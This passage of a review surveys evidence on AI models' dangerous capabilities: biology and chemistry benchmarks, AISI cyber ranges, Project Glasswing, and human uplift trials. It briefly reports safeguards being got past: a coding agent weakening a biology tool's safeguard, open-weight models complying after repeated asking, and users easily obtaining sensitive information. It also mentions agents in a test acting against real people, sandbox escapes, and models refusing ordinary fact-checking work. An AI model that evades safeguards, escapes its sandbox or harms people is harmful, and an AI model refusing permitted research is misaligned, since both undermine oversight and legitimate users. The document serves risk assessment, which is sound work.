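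Even so, keeping code private probably offers less protection than many developers assume, at least for simpler tools. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers may need to be more careful about what they publish, but publishing less would make it harder for other scientists to check and build on the work. Safeguards on the coding agents could help instead. Claude Fable 5, for example, refused to attempt the tasks. But two of the four agents that attempted them were open-weight models, and the best attempt by one of these, Kimi K3, came within 3 percent of the original on the middle tool.

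A developer that releases a tool openly can still try to limit what the tool does. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organization GovAI, argues that such limits are becoming fragile. One of the three researchers, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken the built-in safeguard of an open biological tool in a single weekend. They think the danger from this tool is probably low, because other public tools already outperform it. The test also had no comparison group, and an AI engineer is not a typical novice.

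More broadly, they argue that coding agents blur the distinction between AI that helps novices and AI that helps experts. Researchers used to think of chatbots as making biology more accessible to novices and of specialized tools as letting experts design worse pathogens, but a coding agent can operate, modify and perhaps build the specialized tools for either group.

How much this matters depends largely on data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a tool for predicting protein structures, might cost as little as $50,000 to train on 2026 hardware, but the collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. If dangerous tools would need data that nobody has collected or released, better programming won't bring them much closer. ReproBAIT can't show how much missing data would hold agents back, because its agents received the data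 at the start. It does strengthen the case for protecting sensitive new data sets, since lack of data is one of the few barriers that a coding agent can't remove by programming. Righetti and colleagues recommend protecting such data, checking the identity of people who use the most powerful tools, and making screening mandatory for synthetic DNA orders.

### Thinner evidence on chemistry

There is much less public evidence about chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's chemistry questions are among the better sources. PhD-level chemists scored 48 percent on them, and by 2025 the models' lead over experts was smaller than in biology but growing quickly. The questions cover general knowledge and laboratory technique, so high scores indicate broad competence in chemistry, which is only part of what making a weapon would take. The physical experiments in AISLE are also mostly chemistry,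 but they involve matching colors, which is even further from weapons work.

OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single combined rating, but in its GPT-6.2 system card, the headings for the tests behind the High and Critical levels mention only biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical". Most of the test names refer to viruses, proteins or other biological topics, and none refers to chemistry, though the more general tests may include some chemistry. A High rating in the combined category is therefore better evidence of a model's abilities in biology than in chemistry.

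There is a reasonable case for putting biology first. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person as an infectious disease can. To cause a catastrophe, an attacker would usually have to make and deliver a large amount, and advice from a model does little to remove those obstacles. But a chemical attack could still be a catastrophe under the CNAS definition, and governments may have better evidence that they keep secret. The public evidence that dangerous capabilities are close is much stronger for biology than for chemistry.

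### From a score to a risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what these tests measure and how far they fall short of estimating real-world risk. They fall far short because they measure only capability, which is one factor in a threat model, and they measure it incompletely.

A benchmark leaves out the person using the model. It supplies a clear question, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then judge the answer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026) found that models often gave incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory trial with novices. Someone with training might have caught some of those errors.

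Errors matter more in long projects. If a model gives correct advice on each of ten steps with 90 percent probability, and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that rises to about 60 percent. So a small gain on a benchmark of separate questions could mean a large gain on a whole project. But a person who notices a mistake can repeat the step, which makes the model's first answer less important. A model that reads results well can help its user notice that something has failed, so tests like BioBasicsBench are more relevant to risk than they may look.

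Safeguards also make benchmark scores differ from the help a model actually gives. When Turner, a biosecurity researcher, used a group of AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, and he finished the job by hand. Benchmark scores that exclude refusals wouldn't reflect this. An attacker who asked similar questions would presumably have met some of the same refusals, unless they used an open-weight model without safeguards.

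A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly every available point and a better model can't score noticeably higher. In ReproBAIT, the four agents scored about the same on the simplest tool, all averaging within 2 percent of the original. On the middle tool, their averages with the full paper ranged from 77 to 110 percent of the original.

A developer also can no longer use a saturated test to rule out a dangerous capability. Comparing models with experts can stop being useful well before that point. Models outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, and nobody has established whether a further rise from 61 to 70 percent would make an attack more likely.

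Harder tests solve part of this problem, and the low scores on LabBench and in AISLE show that testers can still find tasks that models do badly. Those scores may not stay low. On BioBasicsBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 23 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a developer that had relied on the older model's poor result as evidence of safety would have needed new evidence for the next major release.

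## Tests of AI models on hacking

Tests of hacking can be more realistic than tests of weapons work. But testers have mostly left out the people who would defend a real network, so the results are hard to apply to real attacks.

### Puzzles, real flaws and simulated networks

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to find and use the weakness to get the flag. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need. In early 2024, models completed just over 10 percent of tasks at the apprentice level, and by late 2025 they completed about half. No model could solve an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, solved 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos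 Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But a puzzle tests one skill at a time, and the solver, unlike a real attacker, knows there is a weakness to find.

Other tests use flaws in real software. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit. An exploit uses a known flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Most benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits.

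OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on one of these, ExploitBench, which consists of 41 known flaws in a web browser component. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, the same model scored 39 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Its training data may have included the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. The model also scored 42.4 percent on a larger benchmark, ExploitGym. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only an estimated 60 to 70 percent of its flaws can be exploited in the way the test requires, so this score is closer to the maximum possible than it appears.

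The most demanding tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company network. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, and also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower includes the kind of computers that control industrial equipment, so it is more relevant to an attack on infrastructure.

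Neither of AISI's ranges had a security team. In a real company, somebody may notice an intruder, disconnect the affected machine and change the passwords, so an attacker also has to avoid being detected. The models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, and they started with access to the network.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of the model, included tasks on evading detection, the skill an attacker most needs against a watchful defender. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on them, barely above the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Scores rose more on simulated network attacks, from 94 to 100 percent, and on finding and exploiting flaws, from 85 to 100 percent.

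### How long a task a model can finish

Test scores are hard to compare over several years because testers have to keep replacing tasks that have become too easy. AISI therefore also estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method.

AISI first assigns each task a length, the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes, so the budget limits how much work the model can do. From the model's success rates, AISI estimates the length of task it would complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes of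 expert time. The estimate holds only for tasks similar to AISI's. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to these estimates for the most capable models at each date to calculate how long the task length takes to double.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

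If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes (16 × 2^(12/8)) at the slower rate, doubling every 8 months, or about 94 minutes (16 × 2^(12/4.7)) at the faster rate, doubling every 4.7 months.

Measured results went far beyond both figures in less than a year. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by spring 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, within the same token budget. Those tasks take experts at least 8 hours, and the longest takes 12. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably completed five of them, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token limit. An 8-hour horizon would be 30 times as long as a 16-minute one. That is almost five doublings, which should have taken about 23 months at the faster rate.

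That comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time. Six tasks is also a very small sample. A model that could do only 80 percent of tasks of that length would still have about a one in four chance of being able to do all six picked at random. AISI can tell that both models did much better than the trend, but not by how much, because its tasks are too short. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

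The token limit also makes the horizons look shorter than they would be in practice. In a later test on a simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run, about 29 times the limit in the horizon tests.

AISI's curve summarizes how a small number of past models did and doesn't account for the causes of progress, such as new training methods or the supply of computing power. AISI says the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Over two years, the earlier estimate of a doubling every 8 months would turn 16 minutes into a little over 2 hours, while the February estimate of 4.7 months would turn it into about 9 hours. The February estimate didn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any single model would have moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but this consistency didn't indicate how Mythos Preview would perform.

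Other groups have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. METR's results for software tasks in general imply about 4.2 months. These studies overlap in methods and models, so they may share some errors, but all of them give a doubling time of well under a year.

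### The hardest simulated network so far

AISI's older tests were nearly exhausted, so it built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Designing, building and securing it took five months. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses.

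AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models took over the target systems in every run they completed, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median time and cost of a successful run:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
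|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage, by setting those five hours against the five months of building, compared passing a test with making one. The models' methods are more informative than their speed. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen in its ranges before.

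The conditions favored the models. A configuration mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold in the company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that AISI had turned off one standard protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. Zero Energy did have automated defenses, but again no person or AI was responding to the attack. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off.

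AISI still describes the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, since a bigger budget, better tools or a person steering the model could improve them. AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker.

This seems to conflict with Irregular's tests, in which GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The same model got through a network that AISI calls hardened, but the two organizations used different targets, and "hardened" has no agreed standard. The definition matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what a model can do to "hardened" targets. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical. A skeptic could accept that and still doubt that either model would get far in a bank's network while a good security team was defending it.

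Testing at this level has itself become risky. AISI suspended its most dangerous hacking tests after agents in one of them acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The Astra models had no internet access in Zero Energy.

### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It did this to give these defenders a head start, and promised up to $100 million in free usage.

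Anthropic said it withheld the model because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It argued that if somebody released a similar model without such safeguards, exploiting flawed software would soon become much cheaper and easier for almost anyone. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, any company that builds a model much better at programming will probably also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

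Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 22, 2026) says that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. The partners also used the project's model for other defensive work, such as helping a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

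Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. They found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated, which means it overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws.

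Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. The people who maintain the software had fixed 75 of an estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of these maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious. He called Glasswing a public relations success, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic says that software companies customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and that publishing sooner would put users at risk. This is a good reason to keep details of unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy left outsiders unable to check most of the total.

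Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and partly agreed with each side. It found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, on a combined index of about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit building. It was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations rose to 262 percent above its 2025 level in May, but the organizations were also spending far more on looking for them.

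One of the better tests of Mythos Preview was on curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Those improvements could help overworked maintainers a lot.

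Anthropic has since released several successors to Mythos Preview. In June, less than three weeks after writing that no company had adequate safeguards, it released a restricted model, Fable 5, to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users. Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, scoring 36.7 percent versus 29.2 percent on one benchmark of complete attacks.

In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its hacking tests. Anthropic also began letting everyone use the public version, Fable 5.1, to look for flaws in source code, but still blocked riskier requests. In November, Mythos 5.2 improved further at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

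The price of models that can hack has fallen quickly. Glasswing participants who had used up their credits paid $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed a price of $8 for a successor that is better at hacking.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026, AI also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. A company can usually fix a flaw in one program, but a serious weakness in a widely used cryptographic method could affect every program that relies on it, and replacing the method can take years.

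OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the weaknesses they had found. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted any further work left to a small team that would coordinate with it.

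*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, says the companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The companies did not announce a pause. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. That may well be true, but cryptographers without access to the findings can't check it.

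Keeping a weakness in a cryptographic method secret gives governments and companies time to replace the method before criminals or hostile states learn to attack it, but only while nobody else discovers the same weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). Her argument is stronger if other developers are close behind. A pause by two American companies would do little to stop a third developer from finding the same weaknesses, and it could leave defenders with less warning.

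### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People who think attackers gain more usually argue that a defender has to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The law firm Stephenson Harwood attributes this warning to AISI and other experts, and argues that AI makes the imbalance worse by shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used in an attack. The Glasswing figures give this some support. Once models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, unfixed flaws accumulate, and anyone with a similar model can find them.

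Attackers may soon have an open-weight model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models from the first half of 2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. If the shorter gap held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

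The open-weight models were also cheaper to use and did little to resist misuse. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made the least progress. When it refused a task, the testers could usually get it to comply by asking again. Safeguards on closed models have been improving. OpenAI reports that in tests that tried to get around the models' safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

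Defenders have advantages too. They usually have the source code, they can search it before releasing the software, and many of them can search at once. They can also fix their own code quickly when they don't depend on volunteers. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The curl result also suggests that repeated searching can leave a well-kept program with few flaws for even a better model to find. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5, which was close to an early version of Mythos Preview in hacking ability, did not cause a catastrophe.

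Each side may be right about a different period. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but thinks it brings new risks in the interim, while flaws are found quickly and fixed slowly. Epoch AI likewise thinks that if models like Mythos became widely available, organizations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. After Zero Energy, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

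The balance between attackers and defenders probably also depends on the target. A browser company can find a flaw, fix it and update most of its users within days. A water company may run old equipment that it can't easily shut down to update, and may have nobody watching its network at night. Such a company gains little from better tools for finding flaws if it can't fix them. Its network is also more like the undefended ones in AISI's earlier tests than a large technology company's is, and an attack on it could do more physical harm.

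## Trials comparing people with and without AI help

AISI's simulated attacks did not show how much a model would help a human attacker. This may not matter much in hacking, because a model that can do the whole job needs little from its user. But in biology, good advice is useful only if somebody can act on it in a laboratory. Several groups have therefore given AI to some people but not others and compared how well they did.

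### How to read an uplift trial

A randomized controlled trial measures uplift by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. The control group, which works without it, can normally still use the internet. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equally talented, patient and well informed, so AI is the most likely cause of any large difference in their results. Observing people who already use AI wouldn't measure uplift, because they may be more able or more determined than people who don't.

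Researchers often report the result as a risk ratio, the share of people who succeed with AI divided by the share who succeed without it. (The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness.) A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the chance of success.

Luck also affects who succeeds, so researchers report an interval with the ratio, usually a 95 percent one. If they repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true ratio. When the interval includes 1, the trial hasn't shown a difference, though there may still be one. The upper end of the interval indicates roughly how large an effect the trial could have missed.

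### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a wet lab, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were better prepared than the general public.

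Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the best models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then offered, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Everyone worked independently in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five harmless tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to find out for themselves which equipment and materials to use. The scientists who graded the results did not know which group each sample came from.

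The main measure, which Active Site had registered in advance, was whether a person completed all three of the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio is therefore:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.0519 ÷ 0.0658 = 0.79

People with AI succeeded about a fifth less often than people without it. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If one more person with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 0.99, and with two more it would have been 1.18.

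Active Site had planned for much higher success rates, about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if AI had tripled them. The trial is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

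The results for individual tasks look better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that completed them:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Extension | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

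AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference on the first core task came closest to significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, AI users did significantly better on that task. This comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and those people may have differed between the groups.

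Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI would make people 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical such task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 percent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a result of the same size on the main measure would have been.

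People with AI also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and those who completed the first core task tended to finish it sooner. The lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it appears, because a group that gets more people through the first step will usually stay ahead on the later ones. Still, an attacker has more than eight weeks, so someone who gets most of the way through may succeed with more time.

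AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though 40 percent never uploaded an image. People who used AI more didn't do noticeably better on the first core task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos can show hand movements that text can only describe. Between weeks two and eight, AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

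An earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave similar hints. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried a basic laboratory task, some with only the internet and others with an OpenAI model as well. The AI users did slightly better, but the trial was too small to show whether that was luck.

The Active Site trial made several things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, and Active Site simplified some of the tasks. But participants had only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home. These conditions applied to both groups, so they matter more for the absolute success rates than for the comparison between the groups.

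About one in 15 novices completed the core tasks using only the internet, and more than half completed the first one. If success on each task had been independent of the others, the rates in the table imply that only about one in 80 people without AI would have completed all three. The actual rate was higher partly because people had to pass the first task before attempting the third, but probably also because the successes were concentrated among a few unusually able people. Average uplift is a poor guide to how much AI would help people like them, and they are the novices most likely to be dangerous.

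### Where the AI users went wrong

Some readers took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was holding novices back, while others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough. To find out, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reanalyzed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, publishing their results in November 2026. They focused on the second core task, in which people had to make a correct plan on a computer before the hands-on step.

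The notebooks showed that planning was a problem more often than the original analysis had suggested. Sixty of the 77 AI users had requested materials, and 56 of them seemed to have requested the right ones. But many had asked for several options, only some of them right, and had then used a wrong one. Only 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded.

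Of the 65 AI users who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 had a faulty plan, and 17 had a workable plan but failed at the hands-on step. Models should be most useful for planning, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that they often gave incorrect advice.

Bad advice from the AI better explains why AI helped so little than why the task was hard, because people without AI received none of this advice and failed about as often. The 41 percent figure also probably overstates how well the average novice would do with a correct plan, because the 29 people who found one may have been more careful or capable than the rest.

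If all 60 people who requested materials had made a correct plan, however, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would have been a large improvement, but most AI users would still have failed, and few of them completed the third core task.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and that newer models also handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models, but it doesn't show how well novices would carry out the advice.

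### Trials on a computer

Early trials asked people to write plans. In 2024, RAND found no significant difference between plans for a biological attack written with and without AI, but the models often refused to help. That year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Both groups did slightly better with it, the experts more so than the students, but the gains weren't statistically significant. Anthropic later gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using its Claude models and others only the internet. AI helped more in these trials, and the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. All these results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so much better.

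More recently, the UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI as for those without it (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The whole interval is well above 1, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figure of 4.7 is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If 20 percent of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54 percent, so AI would make people 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Unless very few people succeeded without AI, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* therefore overstated the result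 by reporting that AI made success almost five times more likely.

The largest gains come from a trial by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks came from eight sets of biology questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity, and the longest took up to 13 hours. For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three.

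The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered most of the question sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who could program, did the longer exercises either with or without AI. The novices had ample time but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favored the novices. Zhang and colleagues describe a gain of about fourfold as the most extreme on any one set, so the ratio of 4.16 is unlikely to be a simple average of the gains. It may be a ratio of odds, like the UK figure.

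Even allowing for all this, AI clearly helped far more with tasks done on a computer than with those in Active Site's laboratory, although both trials used models from roughly the same period. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review of the field, draws the same conclusion. One likely reason is that a model can do the whole task when the task consists of answering questions. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so some novices must have rejected good answers or asked for the wrong thing.

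Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In 2025, those safeguards did little to stop users with no special skill at evading them. Developers have since strengthened the safeguards, as refusals in later tests indicate.

These results also matter for hacking. If a novice adds nothing to what a model can do, or even makes it perform worse, then testing the model alone may measure the danger better than a trial with people. The exception is a skilled attacker, who might help a model continue where it would otherwise get stuck.

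### Trained biologists

Most of these trials tested novices, but many threat models give more weight to people with some training. Anthropic tested such people for the Claude Mythos Preview system card in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

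The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Their protocols were also significantly better than those of six biologists who had only the internet. But no participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, and Anthropic would have considered the result notable only if the average had been below 1.8.

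Reducing the fatal errors from 6.6 to 4.3 still leaves a protocol that fails, but with fewer mistakes to find and correct. A group that can run experiments will discover some of those mistakes on its own, which the trial gave participants no chance to do. Anthropic also warns that a large gap remains between writing a perfect protocol and carrying it out, since the work is difficult even for experts.

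The groups were small and didn't all work under the same conditions. Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. They had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The extra day or chance could explain why the older model seemed better. Either way, differences of about one failure between groups this small mean little.

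As in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the people didn't add much to what the AI could do alone. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures when it did the same task on its own as an agent, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it.

Anthropic changed the trial design for Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Five teams of three people without the relevant expertise planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. Participants' own impressions are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group, because people may credit a model with things they would have found without it.

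Another exercise gave six teams a defensive problem in plant disease. Every team had an expert in using AI. Three teams also had a specialist in the field, and the other three had a biologist from another field. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all the teams with one. The teams had 16 hours to produce their plans, which the graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

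The top two of the six teams both lacked a specialist, which Anthropic considered its strongest evidence that the model might replace rare expertise. But if having a specialist made no difference, this would still happen by chance about 20 percent of the time. The result is consistent with AI making up for the missing knowledge, but six teams are too few to establish that it did. Every team also had AI, so the exercise can't show how much AI improved any team's performance.

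It is still unclear whether AI helps experts or novices more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's chemistry testers also found that Mythos 5 was more helpful to users with more expertise. Yet several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most in areas they knew least about. One of them plausibly suggested that this may be because people don't notice a model's errors outside their own field.

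The Active Site trial could not settle whether experience in biology affects how much people benefit from AI. On the first core task, participants with more experience did not benefit noticeably more than the others. But all the participants were close to being novices, and the trial was too small to detect anything but a large difference.

### How much protection tacit knowledge gives

People who think good scores on computer-based tests won't translate into weapons usually cite tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues argue that biosecurity experts rely on this explanation too much. They think the term covers skills that differ enormously in difficulty, and that grouping them together makes the barrier look higher than it is.

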